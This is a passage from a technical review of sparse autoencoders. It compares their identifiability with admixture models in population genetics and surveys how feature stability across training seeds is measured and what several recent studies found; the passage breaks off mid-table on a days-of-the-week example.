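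*Analysis of Population Structure* (Engelhardt and Stephens, 2010) uses this common form to connect admixture models with principal component analysis (PCA). Both approximate the genotype matrix by a product of two smaller matrices, but the admixture model requires proportions that sum to 1, while PCA requires orthogonal components. The paper adds sparse factor analysis, which pushes weights toward zero where the data allow it and does not restrict the angles between components. It is the closest of the three methods to an SAE.

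*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar family of methods for neural networks, all of which minimize ‖X − ZDᵀ‖². The method is k-means clustering if each code consists of a single weight of 1, PCA if the atoms are at right angles, nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) if neither matrix has negative entries, and an SAE if an encoder computes the codes and only a few weights are nonzero. In genetics, a program by Frichot and colleagues fits the admixture model with a sparse form of NMF, according to *Fast and accurate population admixture inference from genotype data*.

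The constraints on a factorization can change its components even when they barely change the fit. Engelhardt and Stephens applied ADMIXTURE, PCA and sparse factor analysis to genotypes from Africans, Europeans and East Asians, with three components each. Multiplying the weights by the components gave almost the same matrix for all three methods. In ADMIXTURE and sparse factor analysis, each person had a substantial weight on only one component, which represented the allele frequencies of their own group. In PCA, everyone had substantial weights on all three components, and the first was the average of the whole sample.

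The equivalence is easy to check with two groups. If a and e are the allele frequencies of Africans and Europeans, an African can be described by a alone, or by the average (a + e)/2 plus half the difference, (a − e)/2. A European can be described by e alone, or by the same average minus half the difference. Both descriptions give the same frequencies, but only the first needs a single nonzero weight per person, so a preference for sparsity selects it.

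### SAEs as topic models

Topic models link the two fields. The best known, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats a document as a mixture of topics, each with its own word frequencies, so the document's expected word frequencies are a weighted average of its topics' frequencies. Documents correspond to individuals, topics to populations and words to alleles. Van Waaij traces the anchor condition from work on NMF in 2004 to topic models in 2012 and admixture models in 2019.

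Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the SAE loss from a variant of LDA. Instead of words, their model adds up many small vectors to produce a document embedding, a single vector that represents the whole document. Each small vector belongs to one topic, points in roughly that topic's direction and has a random strength. In the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small contributions that align perfectly with their topics, the embedding is

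x = s(θ₁d₁ + θ₂d₂ + … + θₘdₘ) + noise

where the proportions θ sum to 1 and s is the total strength. The sparse code is z = sθ. A code of (3, 1), for example, has a total strength of 4 and proportions of 0.75 and 0.25. If the noise is Gaussian, all proportions are equally likely in advance and s has an exponential prior, then the most probable s and θ are those that minimize the squared error plus a multiple of s. Since s is the sum of the weights, this is the L1 penalty.

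The derivation is less complete than the paper's title suggests. One step requires a large κ, a parameter that controls the total strength, but the L1 penalty appears on its own only when κ = 1. A document drawn from the priors would also contain every topic to some extent, so the priors do not describe sparse data. Exact zeros appear only because the method returns the single most probable code.

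The proportions also depend on the lengths of the atoms, which are set by convention. If we double the length of the second atom and halve its weight, the code (3, 1) becomes (3, 0.5) and the second topic's share falls from 25 to 14 percent, although the reconstruction is the same. We cannot rescale a population this way, because ancestry proportions must sum to 1.

Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes that combine to explain an embedding, rather than mechanisms for steering a network. They show that features make good themes. They merged the 3,072 features of an SAE into 50 to 500 topics and had a language model rate how well each topic's top words belonged together. With 500 topics, the average rating on text was 71 out of 100, compared with 60 for the best of eight other topic models. But their derivation describes how an SAE models its data, so it cannot show what the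 network does with the feature directions. The ratings also don't show whether another SAE would learn the same themes.

### Tokens with one active atom

An anchor individual shows what a population looks like without admixture, and a token with one active atom does the same for that atom. Suppose reconstruction is exact and b′ has been subtracted from every activation vector, leaving aside for now how many atoms are active. Because weights cannot be negative, every vector lies in the cone of the atoms, which is the set of all their sums with nonnegative weights. If each atom is the only active one on some token, the data also contain a multiple of every atom, so the atoms lie in the cone of the data. The two cones are therefore the same, and any other dictionary with a single-atom token for each of its atoms must generate this cone too.

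An edge of the cone is a direction that we cannot obtain by adding other directions in the cone. Any set of vectors that generates the cone must therefore include one along every edge. If every atom in both dictionaries lies on an edge, and no two atoms in the same dictionary share an edge, then each dictionary has exactly one atom per edge, and the two differ only in order and scale. This is essentially van Waaij's argument for anchor individuals, adapted to weights that need not sum to 1.

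Requiring every atom to lie on an edge is restrictive. In the earlier example with atoms at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the middle atom is the sum of the other two, so it does not lie on an edge. Without a preference for sparsity, the data provide no evidence that it exists.

The cone generated by three atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees is the whole plane, so it has no edges. Suppose some tokens activate one atom and others activate two equally. The sum of the atoms at 0 and 120 degrees points to 60 degrees, so a dictionary with atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees also reconstructs every token exactly. Tokens that use two atoms in the original dictionary use one in the new dictionary, and vice versa. Both dictionaries have a single-atom token for each atom, and only the relative frequency of the two kinds of token could favor one dictionary over the other.

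The anchor argument also requires the constant b′ to be close to the activation vector of a token on which no atom is active. If b′ is the mean activation vector, subtracting it leaves vectors that average to zero. The opposite of each one is then a sum of the others, so the cone fills the whole subspace they span and has no edges.

Even when single-atom tokens determine the whole dictionary, they may not determine the codes. For example, the directions (1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1) are the four edges of a pyramid-shaped cone. The first two and the last two both add up to (0, 0, 2), so that vector has two different codes, each using two atoms. Van Waaij proves a similar result for admixture models. If the ancestral populations are not independent, anyone with some ancestry from all of them could equally well have different proportions. A dictionary with more than d + 1 atoms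 in d dimensions always violates this independence condition.

Anchor markers cannot help with such a dictionary either. The counterpart of an anchor marker would be a coordinate in which only one atom has a nonzero entry, and d coordinates can anchor at most d atoms.

Tokens with only one active atom are also rare in practice, since a TopK SAE with k = 40 normally has 40 active atoms per token. The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries don't require such tokens because they use combinations of active atoms instead.

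### Limits of the comparison

The most obvious difference is that an SAE has many more features than an admixture model has populations. Heinzel and colleagues note that researchers rarely use STRUCTURE with ten or more populations. Since there are usually far more markers than populations, the populations can easily be linearly independent, and a different solution with the same fit then has to change everyone's proportions through the same K × K matrix S. In an SAE with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, even if the dictionary is fixed, each token's weights can vary in at least 4,096 − 768 = 3,328 dimensions without changing the reconstruction, and they can vary differently for each token. The limits on the weights rule out most of these alternatives, and sparsity accounts for much more of this than it does in the admixture model.

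Researchers choose the number of components in both models. Engelhardt and Stephens simulated people from five places along a line, with migration between neighboring places. Sparse factor analysis with two components described everyone as a mixture of the two ends of the line, while with five components it gave each place its own component. Both results are reasonable summaries of the same history.

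The ambiguity may also take a different form in SAEs. Equally likely ancestry proportions form a continuous region, whereas researchers often attribute differences between SAEs trained with different seeds to separate local optima. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), for example, distinguishes atoms that reflect real structure from atoms specific to one run's local optimum.

Engelhardt and Stephens' experiments suggest that this difference is not clear-cut. They simulated two separate square habitats and ran ADMIXTURE with eight populations. Some runs placed four populations in each habitat, one per corner, while others placed five in one and three in the other, which suggests separate optima. When they ran sparse factor analysis repeatedly on European genotypes, it produced rotated versions of the same map. They found little sparsity in those data, so there was little to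 fix the axes. An SAE could have both problems, with some runs reaching different optima and others finding rotated versions of the same solution.

One way to test whether two SAEs lie in the same flat region of the loss would be to match their atoms, move one SAE's atoms gradually toward the other's, and measure the loss at each step after recomputing the codes. A constant loss would show that they do, but a rise would be inconclusive because a less direct path might still connect them.

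Interpretability researchers can intervene by removing one atom's contribution from an activation vector and running the rest of the network on the result, while geneticists cannot repeat a migration with one population missing. Geneticists have the advantage that their models concern populations that either existed or did not, whereas a network may have no true set of features.

### Archetypal SAEs

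Fel and colleagues tried to make SAEs more repeatable by tying their atoms to the data. Every atom of an archetypal SAE must be a weighted average of activation vectors, so it lies in their convex hull. Because there are too many vectors to average directly, k-means first reduces them to 32,000 cluster centers. The centers stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights each atom gives them. A relaxed version lets atoms lie a limited distance outside the hull.

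In the admixture model, a constraint like this would amount to requiring an anchor individual for every population, if the populations are independent.

The constraint is weaker for an SAE, where the length of an atom does not matter. If the activation vectors average to zero, their hull surrounds the origin, so it contains a short vector in every direction in which the data vary. The constraint then excludes none of these directions. Fel and colleagues report standardizing the activations, which sets the average of each coordinate to zero.

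Their proposition on stability does not guarantee similar dictionaries either. It bounds the distance between the dictionaries from two runs on identical data by 2√m‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the data matrix. Any two archetypal dictionaries for these data meet this bound.

The evidence for stability is therefore experimental. The table compares dictionaries of 2,000 atoms for the vision model DINOv2. Stability is the average cosine between matched atoms from different runs. Convex NMF is a classical method that also builds its components from data points.

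| | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE | Convex NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.895 | 0.893 | 0.555 |
| Stability | 0.542 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Highest cosine between two atoms | 0.728 | 0.973 | 0.999 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is about as stable as convex NMF and reconstructs the activations almost as well as the TopK SAE. However, at least two of its atoms are nearly parallel, which makes their separate weights harder to determine. It also requires clustering the whole data set before training, and its 2,000 atoms need 64 million averaging weights, whereas an ordinary dictionary of this size has about 1.5 million entries. An archetypal SAE also needs the relaxation to match the reconstruction of a TopK SAE.

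Brzozowski and Chung attribute the stability to shared starting points instead. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, each atom starts at one of the cluster centers, so two runs that use the same centers begin training with identical dictionaries. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison had to reach similar dictionaries from different random starting points. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs with different starting points move toward the same solution.

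To test for stabilization, they trained pairs of SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and measured the average cosine distance from each atom to the nearest atom in the other dictionary. With shared cluster centers, the distance between archetypal SAEs stayed at about zero. With random starting points, it fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. In this experiment, the constraint slowed the dictionaries' convergence.

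The encoders with shared centers still had different starting weights, so the result shows that randomness in those starting weights hardly affects the dictionary, but it does not show that the data determine the dictionary.

Brzozowski and Chung also report that the public code for archetypal SAEs does not center or standardize the activations, although the paper describes doing both. If the activations have a large mean, all cluster centers point partly in the same direction, which raises the cosines between them. For DINOv2, the average cosine between two centers was 0.298 before centering and almost exactly zero after. Skipping centering could therefore inflate the stability score, but an increase of this size would not be enough to explain a value of 0.927.

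Fel and colleagues also tested whether archetypal SAEs recover known objects. They made collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs with one atom per object. They then measured how accurately the weight on a single atom predicted whether an object was present. For DINOv2, the archetypal SAE reached an accuracy of 0.948 and the TopK SAE 0.814. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the set. This is better evidence than stability that the atoms correspond to something real, although the improvement could again come from the starting point instead of the constraint.

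### What agreement between runs can show

PCA is the clearest example of why agreement between runs doesn't prove uniqueness. Engelhardt and Stephens point out that it returns the same components every time because its constraints leave a single best solution, which can be computed directly. Yet for the three continental groups, components that represented group frequencies fitted the data just as well. Repeatable components can also depend heavily on who is in the sample. When Engelhardt and Stephens removed half of the Africans, the PCA components changed noticeably, while the ADMIXTURE results hardly changed.

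The 20 STRUCTURE runs gave similar results, as did the archetypal SAEs, but this agreement does not rule out other solutions that fit equally well. Disagreement between runs would not prove that such solutions exist, because training can end in different spurious minima.

A direct test of uniqueness would search for alternatives, as EMALAM does for ancestry proportions. For an SAE, one could start from a trained dictionary and look for another that is as different as possible but has the same reconstruction error and number of active atoms. Finding one would prove that the data and these two criteria do not determine the dictionary. A failed search would be weaker evidence that they do, because a search over thousands of atoms can easily miss alternatives.

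## How the stability of features is tested

Researchers usually test stability by training the same SAE several times with different random seeds and counting how many features reappear. The count depends on how they match features between runs and score the matches, so figures from different studies are often hard to compare. Researchers rarely search for alternative dictionaries directly.

### Repeating the training run

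In a seed test, the network, layer, training text, dictionary size and training settings stay the same. The seed always changes the SAE's starting weights. Nelson and colleagues also let it affect the rest of training, but Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave every SAE the same activation vectors in the same order. So did Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Differences between runs in these last two studies therefore come from the starting weights.

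Using the same data for every run makes the cause of any disagreement clear, but it also makes the test easier to pass. Dictionaries trained on separately collected activation vectors could differ more than those from two runs on identical data. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that changing the training data, text domain or network might also affect which features an SAE learns.

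Testing stability requires SAEs with different starting weights, and some public SAEs may not meet this requirement. Gemma Scope is a large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between SAEs for neighboring layers in this collection and reported positive results. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose (personal communication) that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. If so, some of the agreement between layers may come from the shared starting weights, as with the archetypal SAEs that started from the same cluster centers.

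### Matching atoms

Since the order of the atoms is arbitrary, the next step is to find each atom's partner in the other dictionary. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for atoms that point in the same direction, 0 for atoms at right angles and −1 for opposite atoms. Suppose two runs, A and B, produce three atoms each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
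| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbor matching pairs each atom in A with the most similar atom in B, even if that atom already has a partner. A1 and A2 both pair with B1, and A3 pairs with B2. The average cosine is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.72)/3, or about 0.86. If a cosine of at least 0.7 counts as a match, all three atoms in A have a match.

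One-to-one matching uses each atom only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine. Here the best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for a total of 1.92. Pairing A2 with B1 would leave A1 with B3 and lower the total to 1.72. The average cosine of the best pairing is 0.64, and only two of the three pairs reach 0.7.

The two methods give different results for A2. A1 and A2 are 18 and 26 degrees from B1, so they are at most 44 degrees apart and their cosine is at least 0.72. Run A therefore has two similar atoms where run B has one. Nearest-neighbor matching correctly finds that B has an atom close to A2, which is enough if we want to know whether B covers that direction. To know whether B has the same list of features, we need one-to-one matching, which correctly finds that A2 has no separate counterpart.

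Nearest-neighbor matching can also give a different result when we start from the other dictionary. The best cosines for B1, B2 and B3 are 0.95, 0.72 and 0.40. They average 0.69, and B3 has no match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore averages the scores from both directions, which gives 0.77 in this example.

Three atoms allow only six one-to-one pairings, but a real dictionary has far too many to try them all, because the number grows so fast with the number of atoms. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without checking every one, in time that grows with the cube of the number of atoms. EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose did their experiment, reports in an earlier write-up of it that matching two dictionaries of 131,072 atoms took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Nearest-neighbor matching takes much less time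 and memory because it handles each atom separately.

In trained SAEs, the two methods usually give nearly the same result. Paulo and Belrose found the same cosine with both methods for the vast majority of atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8 percent of the features matched by either method were matched by both. The difference could be larger for dictionaries with many near-duplicates.

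Two SAE features with similar atoms could still be active on different inputs if their encoder weights differ. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the atoms and once on the rows of the encoder matrix W. They called a feature shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. The average cosine was 0.72 for features whose two matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others. According to EleutherAI, a threshold of 0.7 excludes over 99 percent of the features whose matchings disagree.

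*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for requiring the two matchings to agree. If the encoders and decoders of both runs approach the same set of clearly separated features as the amount of data grows, the probability that the matchings agree approaches 1. The proof assumes that SAEs converge in this way and does not show that they do. Frequent disagreement between the matchings, however, suggests that the SAEs have not converged.

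Researchers can also match features by when they are active. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) records each feature's average weight on each of 50,000 images and matches the features whose averages are most similar across those images. For SAEs and other dictionary-learning methods applied to CLIP, a vision model, matching by activity ranked the methods by consistency in the same order as matching by atoms. The two approaches could still have paired many individual features differently.

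### Scoring the matches

Song and colleagues propose a single score for a pair of dictionaries, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). If bᵢ is the one-to-one partner of atom aᵢ, then

PW-MCC = (|cos(a₁, b₁)| + |cos(a₂, b₂)| + … + |cos(aₘ, bₘ)|) / m

The Hungarian algorithm chooses the partners that maximize this average. The score for the table above is 0.64. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average over all pairs of runs. In their experience, two or three runs are enough for a reliable average.

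Because the formula takes the absolute value of the cosine, an atom can match its opposite. This is appropriate when weights can be negative, but in a ReLU or TopK SAE, opposite atoms are usually active on different inputs, and PW-MCC could count them as identical. Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this by keeping the sign of the cosine.

Because PW-MCC is an average, it can hide large differences between features. Three pairs with a cosine of 0.64 each would also give a PW-MCC of 0.64, but none would reach 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found one large group of pairs with high cosines and another with low cosines, so the average describes few individual pairs well.

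Agreement also varies with how often a feature is active. Song and colleagues grouped the matched features of two TopK SAEs by frequency. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group, active on at most 2.4 of every million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent, active on at least 26,700 per million. PW-MCC weights every feature equally, so having many rare features can lower the score even when the common ones match closely.

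The share of pairs above a threshold, two thirds in the example, is easier to interpret than an average. But it treats a cosine of 0.71 the same as one of 0.99, and doesn't count a pair at 0.69 as a match. The usual threshold of 0.7 is fairly loose, since it allows angles of up to about 46 degrees, but it is far above the cosine of roughly 0.15 expected for the best match among random directions in a typical SAE.

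Chance agreement is much higher in small synthetic tests than in language models. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of 16 atoms in 8 dimensions have a PW-MCC of about 0.6, because the Hungarian algorithm picks the best of many pairings and few pairs of directions in such a small space are nearly perpendicular. A score of 0.6 can therefore be no better than chance in a toy experiment, even though it can indicate substantial agreement in a language model.

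Song and colleagues checked whether pairs of features with a high cosine similarity also have similar meanings. They had GPT-4.1 describe each feature from the text that activated it most strongly, then rate the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 had an average rating of 8.3. The average fell to 4.1 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58, and to 1.7 for those below 0.11.

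One exception was a pair with a cosine below 0.58 that received a rating of 9 because both features responded to the word "yellow". A cosine threshold of 0.7 would count these as different features. The descriptions may also omit real differences, because they are based on only the ten strongest activations of each feature.

### Reappearance probability

Comparing two runs shows whether a feature came back once, but not how reliably it does so. If 75 percent of features have a match in one other run, perhaps three quarters of them always return and the rest never do, or perhaps every feature returns three quarters of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues distinguish these cases by training many SAEs. They choose one run as the anchor and compare it with N others. The estimated reappearance probability of feature i is

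pᵢ = (number of other runs with an atom whose cosine with atom i is at least 0.7) / N

A feature counts as stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and as unstable if it has a match in at most 5%. With 95 other runs, a stable feature has a match in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in at most 4.

It is hard to identify stable features from only a few runs. A feature with a 0.7 probability of reappearing in any other run will reappear in both of two runs 49 percent of the time, but in all of eight runs only about 6 percent of the time. Song and colleagues' advice that two or three runs are enough therefore applies to a dictionary's average score, not to individual features.

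Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether stable features can be predicted from a single run. A classifier that uses six statistics from one dictionary achieves an AUROC of 0.869, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one about 87 percent of the time. It works almost as well on dictionaries from other seeds. Fitting the classifier still requires training several SAEs, and at this accuracy it would misjudge many individual features.

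### Comparing the codes

Two SAEs can learn similar atoms but use them on different inputs. To check for this, we can match the atoms and then compare the codes, using the code overlap from Nelson and colleagues' experiments. Suppose one SAE activates atoms 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some input, and the other activates the counterparts of atoms 1, 2, 3 and 7. Three atoms are active in both SAEs and five in at least one, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

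The TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had fairly similar dictionaries but a code overlap of only 0.398. With k = 40, this means that two codes share about 23 atoms and each has about 17 that the other lacks. Someone listing the active features for one token would therefore get a substantially different list from each run. The overlap is still far above chance, since two random sets of 40 atoms out of 4,096 would usually share none or one.

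Code overlap ignores the size of the weights, so disagreement about an atom that barely makes the top 40 counts as much as disagreement about the largest weight. Nelson and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the two codes, divided by their average length. This relative distance is 0 for identical codes and about 1.4 for codes of equal length with no active atom in common.

The two measures can rank SAEs differently. On Pythia, the version with the multistep encoder had a slightly lower overlap than TopK, but its codes were much closer together, with a distance of 0.297 compared with 0.492 for TopK. Its runs probably differ mostly in small weights.

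Researchers can also test whether two matched features have the same effect on the network by removing each feature's contribution and comparing how the output changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass such a test alongside the number with a high cosine similarity. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

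### What the seed experiments found

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. By their definition, which requires the encoders to match as well, the two SAEs shared only 42 percent of their features. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 atoms shared only 30 percent.

EleutherAI's earlier write-up describes the same setup for Pythia but reports 53 percent. Neither account explains the difference, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the general finding that roughly half of the features had no close counterpart.

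Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia to see whether the missing features would appear in other runs. For each of the nine SAEs, they counted the features that had no match in any of the other eight. On average, these made up about 35 percent of the dictionary, down from 58 percent when there was only one other run. Each new run contained fewer of the missing features than the one before. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the counts significantly better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features might remain unique however many SAEs one trains, though this extrapolates from only nine runs.

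A feature that appears in only one of nine runs may still have a small chance of appearing in others. If it has a 5 percent chance of appearing in any other run, it will be missing from all eight about 66 percent of the time. Many of Paulo and Belrose's 35 percent could be features of this kind.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely, along with reconstruction error and sparsity. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on the residual stream after layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds for each configuration. The best TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.82. For Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 atoms and two seeds, the best score was 0.79.

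A PW-MCC of about 0.80 is compatible with a share of 42 percent. If half of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the PW-MCC would be 0.80, but only 50 percent would pass the threshold. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries on Pythia, did not require the encoders to match, and chose the settings with the highest PW-MCC.

SAEs that recover the true features well can still disagree with each other. In Song and colleagues' synthetic test, SAEs with 160 atoms were trained on data with 80 true features. They matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. The spare atoms are one reason for the gap. Another is that the first score covers only the 80 best atoms of an SAE, while the second covers all 160. If the best 80 pairs between two SAEs averaged 0.95, the other 80 would only need to average 0.59 to bring the overall average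 down to 0.77.

Too few atoms also cause disagreement between runs. With 80 atoms for 800 true features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. No SAE had enough atoms for every feature, so different runs could reasonably reach different compromises. A low PW-MCC alone therefore doesn't show whether a dictionary is too large or too small.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and k = 64, using 1 billion tokens per SAE. Of the features, 52 percent were stable and 10 percent were unstable. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so one would expect about three quarters of the features in one run to have a match in another. These figures imply an average probability of about 0.6 for the 38 percent of features that were neither stable nor unstable.

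Another table in the paper lists 45 percent of features as stable and 8 percent as unstable for the same model, layer and dictionary size, so these shares are approximate. Across models and layers, the unstable share with 16,384 atoms ranged from 0.5 percent at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B to 22 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2, and the stable share ranged from 34 to 68 percent.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell quickly at first and then leveled off, dropping only from about 10 percent at 1 billion tokens to about 8 percent at 10 billion. The share of stable features kept growing, but more and more slowly.

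These unstable shares are much lower than Paulo and Belrose's 35 percent. Both studies trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Pythia-160M. At layer 7, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57 percent of features were stable and 10 percent were unstable. Their SAEs used the residual stream instead of an MLP layer, and they compared only atoms, while Paulo and Belrose also compared encoders. The stricter definition probably explains part of the difference, but the published figures do not show how much.

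### Which SAEs are most stable

The studies seem to disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard SAEs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite for GPT-2, even at similar levels of sparsity, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues.

The next table shows Gerasimov and colleagues' results for layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 atoms. BatchTopK limits the average number of active atoms over a batch of inputs instead of the number for each input. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations at several levels of sparsity.

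| SAE type | Active atoms per input | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
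| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active atoms, the ReLU SAE has far more stable features than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but reconstruction does not explain the whole difference in stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active atoms and the TopK SAE with 32 have similar explained variance, yet 76 percent of the ReLU SAE's features are stable, compared with 62 percent of the TopK SAE's. Likewise, the JumpReLU SAE with 93 active atoms matches the explained variance of the TopK SAE with 80 but has a third as many unstable features.

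Song and colleagues' synthetic test, in which TopK scored 0.97 and the standard SAE 0.63, is weak evidence against this ranking. The test used 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, where random dictionaries score about 0.6, so the standard SAE had barely learned the true features. The test may also have put the standard SAE at a disadvantage, because the true weights were negative half the time, as in Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data, and an SAE that removes negative weights would need twice as many atoms. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps the largest absolute values with their signs. If the experiment used the same encoder, 16 atoms were enough for the TopK SAE.

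Song and colleagues found the same ranking on real activations, so the synthetic test cannot be the whole explanation. TopK scored 0.82 and the standard SAE 0.47 on Pythia-160M, and the scores were 0.79 and 0.57 on Gemma-2-2B.

Dead atoms, which are never or almost never active, are a likely reason some SAEs score lower. Training hardly changes an atom that is never active, so it can remain close to its random starting direction and have no counterpart in another run. PW-MCC includes these atoms in its average. Song and colleagues report that on Pythia, the standard and JumpReLU SAEs had the most dead atoms and the lowest scores. The L1 penalty alone does not seem to be the cause, since Gated SAEs also use it but had few dead atoms and scored 0.74.

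Dead atoms could explain the whole gap between the TopK SAE's score of 0.82 and the standard SAE's 0.47 only if they made up nearly half of the standard SAE's dictionary. This estimate assumes that the standard SAE's live atoms agree as well as the TopK SAE's and that its dead atoms have an average cosine of 0.1. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that trains inactive atoms, which may be why their ReLU SAEs had so few unstable features.

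The choice of settings also favors TopK in Song and colleagues' comparison. They report each type of SAE at the setting that gave its highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia, that was k = 20, the smallest value they tried, and Gerasimov and colleagues' table shows that TopK SAEs are more stable when k is smaller. The standard SAE scored highest with the largest penalty Song and colleagues tried, so a larger one might have improved its score.

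One could test these explanations by applying both scores to the same SAEs, with and without the dead atoms. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a feature as alive only if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* plots stability for all features and for live features only. So far, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty appear more stable than TopK SAEs when few of their atoms are dead, but they need more active atoms to reconstruct the activations equally well.

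### Aligning runs of STRUCTURE

Geneticists face the same matching problem when they repeat an analysis with STRUCTURE or ADMIXTURE. *Clumppling*, which introduces a program for aligning such runs, distinguishes label switching from genuine multimodality, in which runs reach different local optima and group individuals differently.

*An overview of STRUCTURE* explains that CLUMPP, an older program, aligns repeated runs that use the same number of populations (K). Pong, another alignment program, removed label switching from the 20 runs on British and Spanish genomes.

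These programs compare ancestry proportions, which correspond to an SAE's codes, but tests of SAEs usually compare atoms. Matching by ancestry proportions is practical because an analysis has a fixed list of individuals and only a few populations. The closest equivalent for SAEs is to match features by their activity on a fixed set of images, as *Beyond SAEs* does.

Geneticists also tend to compare whole solutions instead of single populations. *Clumppling 2.0* groups runs into modes, which are solutions that still differ after relabeling, and reports how many runs belong to each mode and how similar they are. It included an analysis of people from Cape Verde with 50 runs at each K from 2 to 5. Two SAEs with thousands of atoms are unlikely to agree on every one, so researchers instead measure how often each feature reappears.

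One cannot tell from reappearance probabilities alone whether SAE runs fall into groups. Suppose 1,000 features each appear in half of the runs. The runs might form two groups, one with all 1,000 features and one with none, or each feature might appear independently of the others. The probabilities would be the same in both cases. With 96 trained SAEs, one could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the same features tend to appear together.

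## Unstable features inside repeatable subspaces

When a feature has no match in a second run, the second SAE may have no atoms in that part of activation space, or it may cover the same part with different atoms. Comparing single atoms cannot distinguish these cases. Two runs can learn atoms that span the same plane, or the same higher-dimensional subspace, even when none of the individual atoms match.

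### Days of the week on a circle

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activation vectors from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for 420 sentences that each gave a time and a day of the week. The vectors form a ring along their main principal components. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from one day's average to the next day's, the model's probabilities for day names changed smoothly, so the ring affects the output.

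Suppose the ring is an exact circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and each day 51.4 degrees after the last. Bhalla and colleagues count two atoms as enough for a circle, but this requires negative weights. With nonnegative weights, two atoms reach only the wedge between them, so covering the circle takes at least three. The constant b′ could shift the circle into a wedge, but b′ is the same for every input, so both atoms would then have to be active on every token unrelated to days. The table applies two dictionaries from an earlier example, each with three atoms 120 degrees apart, to the days of the week.

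| Atom in dictionary A | Active on | Atom in dictionary B | Active on |
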